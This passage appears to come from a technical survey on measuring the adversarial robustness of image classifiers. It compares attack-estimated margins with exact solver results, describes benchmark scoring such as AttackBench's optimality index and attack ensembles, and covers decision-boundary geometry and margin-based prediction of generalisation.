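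Some gaps were much larger than the average, and in many cases the exact solution was 30% or 40% closer to the original image than the attack's. Carlini and colleagues found that gradient descent had often first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a worse local minimum. When they moved the starting point slightly towards the exact solution, the attack found that solution. Moving the starting point randomly helped little, so restarts may not fix such cases. An image with a large gap for one wrong class often had large gaps for others too.

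The attack still gave a good estimate of the effect of training. On the 35 l-infinity searches that finished for both networks, PGD training raised the mean exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The mean distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. But in 7 of the 35 cases, PGD training reduced the exact distance, by 12.8% on average.

### Seven attacks and the UG100 dataset

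Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison, using 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. For each dataset, they trained three architectures in three ways: ordinary training, PGD training, and PGD training with additions that make a network easier to verify. The 18 networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. Their accuracy without an attack was 84–96% on MNIST but 32–56% on CIFAR-10.

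On each image, Marro and Lombardi ran the basic iterative method, PGD, FGSM, DeepFool, the Brendel and Bethge attack, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and uniform random noise. For attacks that need a fixed budget ε, they tried different values and finished with a binary search. They kept the smallest successful l-infinity perturbation that any of these methods found, then computed the exact margin with MIPVerify, the solver by Tjeng and colleagues.

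The attacks had two groups of settings. The "strong" settings mostly allowed thousands of steps, while the "balanced" ones usually allowed 100 or 200.

| Image collection and settings | Mean overestimate | Within 1/255 of the exact margin | Mean R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, strong | 4.09% | 79.8% | 0.992 |
| MNIST, balanced | 4.65% | 77.8% | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10, strong | 2.21% | 98.4% | 0.997 |
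| CIFAR-10, balanced | 2.04% | 98.7% | 0.998 |

R² is the share of the variation in exact margins that a straight-line formula can predict from the attack distances. A value near 1 means the overestimates are regular enough to correct. If an attack's distances were always exactly 10% too high, R² would be 1, and dividing them by 1.1 would give the exact margins. But R² also depends on how widely the margins vary, so the percentage error on some images can be large even when R² is high.

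The extra computation for the strong settings brought little benefit. The balanced attacks took about 8 hours on one desktop computer, whereas the whole experiment with the strong attacks and the solver took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

With the strong settings, the mean overestimate ranged from 0.26% on one CIFAR-10 network to 8.76% on a PGD-trained MNIST network. It was higher after PGD training than after ordinary training for all six architectures; on one CIFAR-10 architecture, it rose from 1.62% to 4.42%. A comparison based on attacks may therefore slightly exaggerate how much PGD training increases the margin.

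No single attack matched the pool. For each collection, the next table starts with the single attack with the highest R² and adds one attack at a time. All attacks use the strong settings.

| Attacks in the pool | Added for MNIST | Overestimate | Added for CIFAR-10 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PGD | 10.98% | DeepFool | 6.11% |
| 2 | Carlini and Wagner | 7.99% | PGD | 4.71% |
| 3 | Brendel and Bethge | 4.71% | Carlini and Wagner | 2.54% |
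| 4 | DeepFool | 4.36% | Brendel and Bethge | 2.21% |
| 5 | Basic iterative method | 4.09% | Basic iterative method | 2.21% |

FGSM and random noise did not measurably improve the pool. Noise alone overestimated the margin by 414% on MNIST and 1,207% on CIFAR-10. An attack that does badly on average can still improve a pool, because only its best results count. With its strong settings, the Brendel and Bethge attack overestimated the margin by an average of 509% on CIFAR-10, yet removing the attack from the full pool raised the pool's overestimate from 2.21% to 2.54%.

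Marro and Lombardi released the exact and attack-generated adversarial examples as a dataset called UG100. Anyone can run a new attack on the same networks and images and compare the distances it finds with the true margins. The original pool of attacks did not include FMN or Auto-PGD, so the published overestimates do not cover them.

The figures also leave out images for which MIPVerify could not prove that the perturbation it found was the smallest. These made up on average 12% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images. On one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, MIPVerify solved only 56% of the images. Attacks may do worse on the unsolved images if the same features make an image hard for both attacks and the solver.

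### How far the results carry over

The networks in UG100 are far smaller and less accurate than those in most robustness research. Tjeng and colleagues did apply their solver to a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, and it determined whether the network was robust at a budget of 8/255 for all but 0.31% of the images. PGD found errors on 76.5% of images, and the true figure was between 77.3% and 77.6%. But certified training had made this network easier to verify, and it misclassified 72.9% of images without any attack, so its results are weak evidence about an accurate network with ordinary training.

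Attacks on small networks don't always have small errors either. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify planted inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else nearby. Although the inputs had only 10 to 75 numbers, AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps both missed the same 206 planted errors. Each was close to the edge of the budget, where PGD had also done worst in the experiments by Tjeng and colleagues. On the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the planted errors were on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classified correctly, so the misclassified regions were probably tiny. Ordinary training may rarely produce such regions, but a low average overestimate on other networks cannot rule them out.

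Verifiers missed most of the planted errors too, and three of them falsely claimed to prove that some of the networks were robust. Zhou and colleagues traced the false proofs from two verifiers to a shared software bug, which the developers then fixed. A lower bound on the margin can therefore be wrong if the program that computes it has a bug. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of SoundnessBench in which every instance contains an error, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug.

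Newer verifiers rely less on mixed-integer programming. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate bounds. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. It uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Verifiers in the competition must decide whether a property holds over a given set of inputs, so for robustness each answer gives only an upper or a lower bound on the margin.

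Rounding also limits how precisely anyone can locate the boundary. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can classify an input very close to the boundary differently. In 2026, the organisers gave full points for a counterexample if its outputs missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, but they did not treat such a counterexample as evidence against another verifier's proof.

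## Attacks ranked against one another on large networks

Exact solvers cannot handle most large networks, so nobody knows how far the distances an attack finds on them are from the true margins. Researchers can still run many attacks on the same images and compare each result with the best one found. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues turned this comparison into a score. Earlier comparisons had mostly used a single point on the robustness curve, such as the success rate at one budget or the median distance.

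### The attack frontier and the optimality index

The attack frontier consists of the smallest distance, for each image, at which any attack in a pool causes an error. These distances give the lowest robustness curve that the pool can produce. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calls this curve the best-known lower bound on robustness, but a new attack could still lower it.

The attack optimality index compares the area under an attack's robustness curve with the area under the frontier's. Both areas run from zero to ε₀, the smallest budget at which the frontier's curve reaches zero. If c is the network's accuracy without an attack,

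index = (c · ε₀ − attack's area) / (c · ε₀ − frontier's area).

The product c · ε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that never causes an error. Such an attack has an index of 0, and an attack that matches the frontier on every image has an index of 1.

Suppose a network classifies three images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Other attacks find closer examples for the second and third images, so the frontier is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and ε₀ is 0.8.

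| Budget | Robust accuracy, attack | Robust accuracy, frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The areas are 0.5 for the attack and 0.467 for the frontier, so the index is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.467) = 0.9.

On average, the attack's distances exceed the frontier by 12.5%, not by the 10% that an index of 0.9 might suggest. The index also excludes everything beyond ε₀, so it would still be 0.9 if the attack had failed completely on the third image.

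A single very robust image can raise the index a lot. If the network also classifies a fourth image correctly, and its distance is 8 for both the attack and the frontier, ε₀ rises to 8 and the index to 0.99, although the attack does no better on the first three images. Cinà and colleagues intended a milder penalty on robust networks because they are harder to attack. But an attack with an index of 99% can still overestimate the distance by much more than 1% on typical images.

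### How AttackBench runs its tests

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, counting an implementation once for each norm it supports. They then ran 35 of these on four ImageNet networks. The code came from six public libraries and from the attacks' designers. All attacks kept their default settings, except for changes needed to fit a common limit on computation.

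The limit was 2,000 queries per image, where each forward or backward pass through the network counts as one query. An attack that needs one of each per step can take up to 1,000 steps. AttackBench counts the queries with a wrapper around the network. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns a correct classification and a gradient of zero, so the attack makes no more progress but its code can finish without crashing. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example of the run, because many implementations return only the last one.

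Fixed-budget attacks need an extra search because their perturbations usually lie well past the decision boundary. AttackBench runs each of them ten times per image with different budgets. In l-infinity it starts at 1/255, then doubles the budget after a failure or halves it after a success. Once it has a budget that fails and one that succeeds, it uses the remaining runs for a binary search between them. The ten runs share the 2,000 queries, so each run gets about 100 steps.

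### The best attacks in each norm

The table shows the attack with the highest average index across the networks for each image collection.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| l1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD, 98% |
| l2 | DDN and Auto-PGD, 92.9% | DDN, at least 98.1% |
| l-infinity | targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% | targeted Auto-PGD, 99.2% |

σ-zero is a gradient attack designed for l0. PDPGD, short for primal-dual proximal gradient descent, is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts its penalty for correct classification during the run. FMN came second in l0 on CIFAR-10, with 85.3%, and fifth in l2, with 90.8%. Members of the AttackBench team had helped to design σ-zero, DDN and FMN. They scored every attack by the same rule, but default settings favour attacks whose designers chose good ones.

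Auto-PGD was designed for fixed budgets, but with the search over budgets it was the best attack or close to it in every norm except l0, which it does not support. The search can be slow. In l1 on ImageNet, Auto-PGD took 1,086 seconds and PDPGD took 339, and their scores on the index differed by less than one point.

Nearly all of the leading attacks discard the gradient's length, and none of those that ranked first uses a fixed step size.

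No attack matched the frontier on every network, and an attack with a good average can still fail almost completely on one of them. In l2, the original version of FAB had an index between 84% and 97% on four of the CIFAR-10 networks but only 1.4% on the fifth, the network by Xiao and colleagues. FAB had also failed on that network in Croce and Hein's tests.

### When the same attack gets different scores

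Two implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. On CIFAR-10 under the l1 norm, the original Auto-PGD had an index of 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public library, had about 26%. The library's version makes five random starts by default instead of one, and the extra starts used up the queries before the search could reach smaller budgets.

The loss function caused an even larger gap between the two implementations of Auto-PGD on ImageNet. The Adversarial Library uses the difference-of-logits-ratio loss by default, while the original code used cross-entropy. In l2, Auto-PGD had an index of 95.9% in the Adversarial Library and 36.2% in the original code, and in l-infinity it had 97% and 39.1%. A researcher who ran only the original version could have concluded that Auto-PGD was a poor attack, or that the networks were much more robust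 than they are.

Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that stopped attacks from running. The original Brendel and Bethge attack crashed unless the classifier got every starting image wrong, and one library's l0 version of FMN crashed during the projection.

Some scores near the bottom of the ranking do not fit the definition of the index. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, one library's l2 Auto-PGD made a single forward pass and no backward passes. It can have "succeeded" only on images the network already misclassified, 5.2% of the total. Its index should be zero, but the published figure is 66.2%. This problem is unlikely to affect the leading attacks, which caused errors on nearly all images.

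### Building an ensemble from the pool

The best attack to combine with another may not be the one with the next-highest index. In the three-image example, suppose a second attack finds distances of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, and a third finds 0.2, 0.45 and 0.85.

| Attack | Index alone | Index together with the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | – |
| Second | 0.6 | 1 |
| Third | 0.95 | 0.95 |

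The second attack is the weakest of the three, but it is the best one to combine with the first because it does well on the images where the first does badly.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues choose attacks by what each adds to an ensemble. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN, σ-zero, PDPGD and APGDmin, their own version of Auto-PGD. Each attack can run untargeted or target any of nine wrong classes, and most can also restart from five random points. Each run may use up to 1,000 queries, and the frontier comes from all these runs at full length.

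The algorithm starts with an empty ensemble. At each step, it gives more queries to whichever run raises the average index most per added query, until it reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. The larger ensembles extend the smaller ones, so a researcher can start with 4,000 queries and add more later if necessary.

The 12,000-query ensembles divide their queries as follows:

| Norm | Queries for each attack |
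|---|---|
| l0 | σ-zero 8,500, PDPGD 3,200, FMN 300 |
| l1 | APGDmin 9,000, PDPGD 2,700, FMN 300 |
| l2 | PDGD 6,100, ALMA 3,000, APGDmin 2,900 |
| l-infinity | APGDmin 7,500, PDPGD 3,500, FMN 1,000 |

PDGD is closely related to PDPGD, and ALMA also adjusts its penalty as it runs. DDN received no queries in l2, although it had ranked first for that norm in AttackBench. The two projects used different networks and pools, so their rankings may not be directly comparable. An attack can also rank first on its own but add little to a group.

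### The comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues used 30 networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, nearly all trained to resist attacks. They built the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on the other 13, using 1,000 images for each network and norm. The average index differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups, so the choice of attacks carried over well to new networks.

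Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines to get a robustness curve. The table compares AutoAttack with the 12,000-query ensembles on the 13 test networks. The last two columns give the number of networks on which the ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Mean index, AutoAttack | Mean index, ensemble | By index | By robust accuracy at the standard budget |
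|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| l2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| l-infinity | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The ensembles' clearest advantage was in l2. On one ImageNet network at an l2 budget of 3, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average in l-infinity at the standard budget, which is the test most users run it for.

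The small difference in the l-infinity index is weak evidence that the ensemble is better, because straight lines between AutoAttack's measured points lie above the true robustness curve where it flattens out, which makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. At one budget, AutoAttack used at most about 7,000 queries per image on the test networks, and often far fewer, because it stops attacking an image once it succeeds. For a whole curve, the number of queries AutoAttack needs grows with the number of budgets, while the ensemble's stays the same.

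### Rankings that change with the budget

One network can be more robust than another at a small budget but less robust at a larger one. Suppose the distances for three images are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on network A, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 on network B. At a budget of 0.45, A classifies one image correctly and B classifies two. Their robustness curves cross at 0.5, and at 0.6 A still classifies one image correctly while B classifies none.

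Scionis and colleagues found such crossings on real networks. At the standard l2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and colleagues had 70.3% robust accuracy and one by Maini and colleagues had 58.9%, but the order reversed at larger budgets. Wang and colleagues trained their network against l-infinity attacks, while Maini and colleagues trained theirs against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together.

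To see how common such changes are, Scionis and colleagues ranked the networks by AutoAttack's results at each of ten budgets. In l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. In l-infinity, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. Some of these moves may mean little, because one percentage point is only ten images and several networks had nearly equal scores. In l-infinity, they saw only one pair of networks change order beyond the standard budget, so most of the other changes probably occurred at smaller budgets.

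The defence optimality index ranks networks without a fixed budget. The defence frontier is the largest distance that the ensemble finds for each image on any of the networks. In the example, these distances are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The index is the area under a network's robustness curve divided by the area under the defence frontier's curve. Each area equals the average distance, with a distance of zero for images that the network already gets wrong. Network A therefore has an index of 0.467/0.6, or 78%, and B has 0.4/0.6, or 67%.

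This index can also change which network ranks first. At the standard l-infinity budget on CIFAR-10, a network by Gowal and colleagues was third, with 66.7% robust accuracy, behind two others at 67.9% and 67.8%. By the defence optimality index it was first, with 87.7%, compared with 83.8% and 83.7%. In the other three norms, however, it ranked between 13th and 16th of the 20 networks.

An average distance has drawbacks too. A few images with very large margins can raise it, and it does not show whether a network is robust at the distances that matter for a particular use. Scionis and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the curves as well.

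They also propose a way to save queries. If a new network's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, a researcher can reject the new network without running more queries, because they can only lower its curve. But the established network's curve is also only an upper bound, so a stronger attack could lower it below the new network's curve and reverse the decision.

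### Errors that the whole pool misses

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran Auto-PGD, a well-regarded attack, on 800 images that an ImageNet network classified correctly. With an l1 budget of 20, it succeeded on 63.5% of them. When they also limited the change to each pixel value to 32/255, it succeeded on 78.75%. Every perturbation that meets both limits was also available to the original attack, so the original attack missed adversarial examples that existed for at least 15% of the images.

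Without the limit, Auto-PGD did worse than both FMN, which succeeded on 76% of the images, and SLIDE, an older l1 attack that succeeded on 71%. Adding the limit raised Auto-PGD's success rate above both of those rates.

Each attack in that test made only one run of 100 steps, and an attack given more computation may find some of the examples it missed. On 700 images and a different ImageNet network, Shirian and colleagues ran Auto-PGD five times with and without a limit of 64/255 on the change to each pixel value. The advantage of the limited version shrank from 4 percentage points after one run to 2 after five. After five runs, the limited version still succeeded on 18 images where the unlimited version did not. The unlimited version may have found errors on some of these images, because the comparison kept only the perturbation with the highest loss from the five runs, and that perturbation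 does not always cause an error.

The optimality index cannot reveal an error that every attack in the pool misses. Suppose the third image in the first example has a true margin of 0.3, but no attack finds an adversarial example closer than 0.8. The attack's published index would be 0.9, while a comparison with the true margins would give 0.67. Such shared failures have occurred on small networks, where AutoAttack and PGD missed the same planted errors.

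A high index on a large network shows that an attack does nearly as well as the rest of its pool, but the whole pool could still overestimate the margins. A new attack can lower the frontier and with it the index of every older attack, so scores from different pools are not comparable. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only white-box gradient attacks and is unreliable for networks that mask their gradients. They suggest adding black-box attacks, since the frontier needs only a distance for each image.

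## Measuring margins around test images

Measuring a network's margins requires turning attack results into one distance per image and then summarising those distances. A successful attack never underestimates the margin of a single image, but the average over many images can still be too low if some attack runs fail.

### From attack results to distances

The simplest procedure, a sweep, runs PGD at each budget on a grid and records the smallest budget that causes an error. A coarse grid makes the recorded distance imprecise. With budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels, an image with an l-infinity margin of 4.1 levels gets a recorded distance of 8, almost twice the true value. All margins below the smallest budget get the same distance, so this grid can't distinguish between the many margins well below one level that Pintor and colleagues found for ordinary ImageNet networks.

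Robust accuracies at several budgets also bound the mean margin. Suppose a network classifies 90% of images correctly without an attack, 60% at a budget of 2, 30% at 4 and none at 8. If images misclassified without an attack count as zero, the mean recorded distance is 0.9 × 2 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.2. With a perfect attack, the true mean would lie between 1.8 and 4.2. A real attack may miss errors, so the true mean could be lower than 1.8.

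Bisection locates a boundary crossing along one direction almost exactly, but it cannot correct a poor direction. If the line crosses the boundary more than once, bisection may also settle on a farther crossing. A minimum-norm attack can correct its direction but may stop in a local minimum or run out of steps.

The earlier two-dimensional example, with a margin of 0.866, allows a direct comparison:

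| Procedure | Distance | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at budgets of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | 1 | 15% |
| PGD with a budget of 2, then bisection | 0.908 | 5% |
| Ten steps of FMN | 0.891 | 3% |
| PGD at the four budgets, then bisection from the first success | 0.869 | 0.3% |

Sweeping the attack budget and then bisecting works best here. An attack with a budget close to the margin finds nearly the right direction, and bisection then removes the perturbation's excess length.

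### Failed runs

Suppose five images have margins of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 on network A, and margins twice as large on network B. A perfect attack with a maximum budget of 8 fails on one image for A and on two for B.

| | Network A | Network B | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean | 4.8 | 9.6 | 100% |
| Mean without the failed runs | 3 | 4 | 33% |
| Mean with failures recorded as 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 40% |
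| Median with failures counted as "above 8" | 3 | 6 | 100% |

Dropping the failed runs removes the images with the largest margins, and removes more of them from B, the more robust network, so most of B's advantage disappears. Recording the maximum budget as the margin for each failed run helps only a little. The median is correct as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images, and a robustness curve is correct up to the maximum budget.

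Dropping failures also makes weak attacks look stronger. An attack that succeeds only on the easiest images will have a smaller mean distance than one that succeeds on all of them, so the mean distance needs to be reported with the failure rate.

### Fifty directions around each image

A single distance doesn't show whether the boundary comes close to an image at one spot or in many directions. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) examines this question using 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all the study's networks classified correctly. It compares ordinary training with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images perturbed by an attack on its current weights.

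Their attack penalises the size of the perturbation and has no fixed budget. It minimises

1 / L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖,

where L is the cross-entropy loss and a binary search chooses the weight κ. The perturbed image must be valid and the network must misclassify it. If κ is too small, the attack can still overshoot, because the first term keeps falling as the loss rises beyond the boundary.

After finding one perturbation, the attack searches for the shortest successful one at right angles to it, then for one at right angles to both, and so on. Paiton and colleagues stopped after 50 perturbations per image. If every search found the shortest perturbation available, the distance could never fall from one direction to the next, because each search has one more constraint than the last.

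The l2 distance grew smoothly, with the largest increases in the first few directions. Paiton and colleagues report accuracy at several perturbation lengths for two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training at a perturbation size of 0.5. Dividing each figure by the network's accuracy without an attack gives the share of the 100 images on which a perturbation of that length fails:

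| l2 length | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 11% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |

For the ordinary network, the median distance was just over 0.1 in the first direction and still below 0.25 in the tenth. For the adversarially trained network, it was between 0.5 and 1 in the first direction and between 1 and 2 in the tenth.

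The five lengths form a coarse grid, but they still show a large effect of adversarial training. In the first direction, the mean distance was at most 0.19 for the ordinary network and at least 0.64 for the adversarially trained one, more than three times as large. According to the paper's abstract, distances shrink after adversarial training, but in the measurements they grow. Attack error is unlikely to explain a threefold difference, since pools of attacks on small networks overestimated margins by only a few per cent on average.

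Paiton and colleagues also checked the boundary between these directions. They drew 100 random directions from the space spanned by the first few perturbations and found the boundary along each one by binary search, then repeated this for spaces of up to 50 dimensions. Between the original directions, the boundary usually stayed close to the image but was sometimes much farther away. For one image and the ordinary network, the mean distance over random directions in the 50-dimensional space was only 0.093. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fill large connected regions near an image, contrary to an early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that such examples are isolated.

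The averages over random directions are biased, however, because Paiton and colleagues left out directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range. In some spaces this removed up to 60% of directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. The missing directions were probably those with the most distant boundaries. The ordinary network lost more of them, so these averages may exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training. The distances in the table don't have this bias, because the attack found all 50 perturbations for every image.

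The experiment was harder on MNIST, where the attack found fewer than 30 perturbations for over 95% of the images. At an l2 length of 4, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 37.5% in the ninth direction to 32.7% in the tenth, as if the boundary had moved closer. This is probably because the calculation excluded images without a tenth perturbation, and the remaining images had closer boundaries.

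### How the boundary bends

Curvature measures how sharply a surface bends. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, and a flat surface has zero curvature. For CIFAR-10, the decision boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, each measured along a surface direction perpendicular to the others. Paiton and colleagues count a curvature as positive where the boundary bends around the image and negative where it bends away.

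Curvature can show that a boundary point is not the nearest one to the image. If the boundary bends around the image with a radius smaller than the point's distance from the image, neighbouring boundary points must be closer. In the two-dimensional example, the boundary has a radius of curvature of 0.5 at (1, 0), which is 1 unit from the origin, so that point cannot be the nearest. At (0.5, 0.71), the radius is about 2.6 and the distance is 0.87, so curvature does not rule the point out. A point that is not ruled out may still be only a local minimum, with a closer part of the boundary elsewhere.

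Paiton and colleagues measured curvature near 50 of the images, using ten adversarial directions for each. Curvature depends on second derivatives, so they trained these networks with a smooth activation function instead of ReLUs. They also tested their formula on spheres. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, every curvature should be 1. Their formula's error was negligible, while two earlier formulas had average errors of 150 and 0.1. One extra zero among ten otherwise correct values would produce an average error of exactly 0.1, so the second of these formulas may be less flawed than it appears.

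Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary bent both towards and away from the image at every point they measured. For the ordinary network, the average curvature tended to be negative near the images. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter. The difference between the two networks was clearest in the directions of the adversarial perturbations and smaller in random directions. Two much larger networks showed largely the same pattern, although the team tested them on only ten images. Across the experiments, the training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the accuracy did.

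A flatter boundary should make margins easier to measure, because the best attack direction depends less on the budget. Yet Marro and Lombardi found that attacks on small networks overestimated margins more after PGD training. This finding may be compatible with a flatter boundary, since an attack can reach a flat part of the boundary and miss a closer part in another direction.

### Margins and accuracy on new images

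Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, tested whether networks with larger margins classify new images more accurately. They used 550 networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation, a network's performance on data it has not seen. The competition divided the networks into eight tasks. All networks in a task learned from the same images but had different settings, such as depth or batch size.

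For each network, Mouton and colleagues averaged the margin over up to 5,000 training images that the network classified correctly. They used training images because the aim was to predict test accuracy without test data. They ranked the networks by margin and by test accuracy, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs of networks that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

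| Measure | Average correlation over eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Plain margin, linear formula | 0.24 |
| Plain margin, repeated steps (DeepFool) | 0.09 |
| Restricted margin, linear formula | 0.58 |
| Restricted margin, repeated steps (DeepFool) | 0.66 |
| Margin measured at the first hidden layer | 0.51 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that the rankings agree on about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. DeepFool, which repeats the linear estimate, predicted test accuracy worse than a single estimate did, so imprecise distances are unlikely to be why plain margins predicted it poorly.

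Mouton and colleagues think the cause is the direction of the nearest boundary. In MNIST, for example, the border pixels are black in every training image. Brightening them may take an image across the boundary, but no ordinary test image differs from the training images in that way. The distance to the boundary in such a direction is therefore a poor predictor of test accuracy.

They restricted the search to directions in which the training images vary most. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by the variance they explain. Mouton and colleagues kept only the first three to eight, depending on the image collection. The linear formula becomes

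distance ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖P(∇z_y − ∇z_j)‖₂,

where z_y and z_j are the logits of the true class and another class, and P keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in the chosen directions. If the logit gap is 3 and the difference between the gradients is (3, 4), the plain distance is 3/5 = 0.6. If only the first coordinate may change, the distance is 3/3 = 1.

For the more precise version, Mouton and colleagues adapted DeepFool to take a quarter of the estimated step each time and stay within the valid pixel range. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) describes a related version for plain margins that can also step back after crossing the boundary and returns the point where the two highest scores are closest. This reduces overshoot, but the point can fall just short of the boundary, so the distance isn't a guaranteed upper bound on the margin.

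Mouton and colleagues compared their best version of each measure and found that the restriction helped on seven of the eight tasks. The correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.80 on one set of CIFAR-10 networks, and from −0.14 to 0.80 on a set trained on photographs of flowers. The exception was a set trained on CINIC-10, another collection of small photographs, where it fell from 0.36 to 0.23. On the competition's own measure, restricted margins averaged 27.0 over the four held-out test tasks, compared with 23.6 for the best earlier method Mouton and colleagues knew of.

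Two further tests support their explanation. As they added more directions, the correlation fell towards that of plain margins. When they used ten lower-ranked directions instead, the margins also predicted test accuracy less well. But restricted margins worked poorly for comparing networks of different depths. In one task, margin was clearly related to accuracy both among networks with two convolutional layers and among networks with six, but the relationship differed between the two groups.

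Plain margins failed less predictably, and no single setting explained the failures. Mouton compared pairs of networks that differed in only one setting and found an average correlation of 0.38 for depth and −0.12 for batch size, with large differences between tasks.

A restricted margin is a poor measure of security because an attacker can use any direction. A network could have large restricted margins and still misclassify an image after a tiny perturbation of its border pixels.

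### Boundary size from single steps

*Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) uses attacks to estimate the size of the boundary instead of the distance to it. The region within a small distance ε of a smooth surface has a volume of about 2ε times the surface's area. The share of random points within ε of the boundary is therefore roughly proportional to the boundary's size.

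To estimate this share, Burfitt and colleagues drew 100,000 points, took one FGSM step from each and counted how many changed label. The steps had l-infinity sizes between 0.0003 and 0.003, all less than one brightness level. The points came from small cubes around the training images in one version, and around boundary points between training images of different classes in another.

They applied the method to networks with different rates of dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. For convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the boundary near the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the highest test accuracy. Fully connected networks showed no such consistent pattern.

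A change of label after one FGSM step proves that the boundary is within ε. Apart from sampling error, counting these changes can therefore underestimate the number of points that close to the boundary but cannot overestimate it. Burfitt and colleagues argue that one step misses few points because the steps are so short and ReLU networks are linear over small regions. The gradient probably does change little over less than one brightness level, so further steps may add less than they do at the usual budgets.

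Very short steps don't help if the gradient is zero. Burfitt and colleagues saw zero gradients increasingly often when training continued long past the best test loss, especially at points far from the boundary. If the attack fails at a point farther than ε from the boundary, the result is still correct. But very large logits can also make the gradient vanish close to the boundary, and the cross-entropy gradient may not point towards the nearest of several classes.

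If FGSM missed the same share of points on every network, the comparison between networks would still hold. But dropout might change that share, since it can affect how confident a network becomes. Part of the measured change in boundary size could then come from the attack. Burfitt and colleagues ran no stronger attack on the same points, so the size of this effect is unknown. A short PGD run on a few thousand of them would give an estimate. Sampling error matters much less, because the chance of an error of 0.01 or more in the share is about two in a billion.

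### Comparing groups of people

Attack distances can also show whether a classifier is less robust for some groups of people than for others. A face classifier might be 90% accurate for each of two groups but have a median l2 distance of 0.4 for one and 0.2 for the other. Smaller disturbances would then cause errors for the second group, despite the equal accuracy.

Comparing the measured margins of two groups of test images is only fair if the attack works equally well on both. Suppose the true margin is 0.3 for every image, but the attack overestimates it by 5% for one group and by 40% for the other. The measured distances would be 0.315 and 0.42, a difference that comes entirely from the attack. Pooling several attacks reduces this risk.

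Leaving out photographs that the classifier already gets wrong can make a group with many errors seem more robust than it is, because only its easier photographs remain. Researchers can avoid this by counting the misclassified photographs as having zero distance and comparing whole robustness curves. Even then, a difference between groups may come from the photographs rather than from how the network treats the people in them, for instance if one group's photographs have lower contrast.

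## Adversarial training with a fixed perturbation size

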